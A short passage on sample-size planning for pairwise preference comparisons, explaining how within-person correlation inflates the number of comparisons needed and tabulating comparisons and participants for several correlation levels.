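Detecting a 60% preference would take only about 190 comparisons. Detecting a difference between two versions of the task, such as 60% without the reference and 55% with it, would take about 1,530 comparisons in each group. The same comparisons can also test the other two changes, because each person's task combines all three.

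One person's choices aren't independent, however. If each person judges *m* pairs, the number of comparisons has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. Here *r* measures how alike one person's choices are, from 0 (no more alike than choices by different people) to 1 (always the same). With 20 pairs each, the 780 comparisons become:

| How much people differ | Comparisons | People |
|---|---|---|
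| Not at all (*r* = 0) | 780 | 39 |
| Slightly (*r* = 0.05) | 1,530 | 76 |
| Noticeably (*r* = 0.2) | 3,750 | 188 |
| Two groups with strong, opposite preferences (*r* = 0.8) | 12,700 | 640 |

The last row uses the earlier example of a crowd split 60 to 40 between opposite preferences. Having each person judge 20 pairs is useful here because it reveals the two groups. It hardly improves the estimate of the average, which would be just as good with 780 people judging one pair each.
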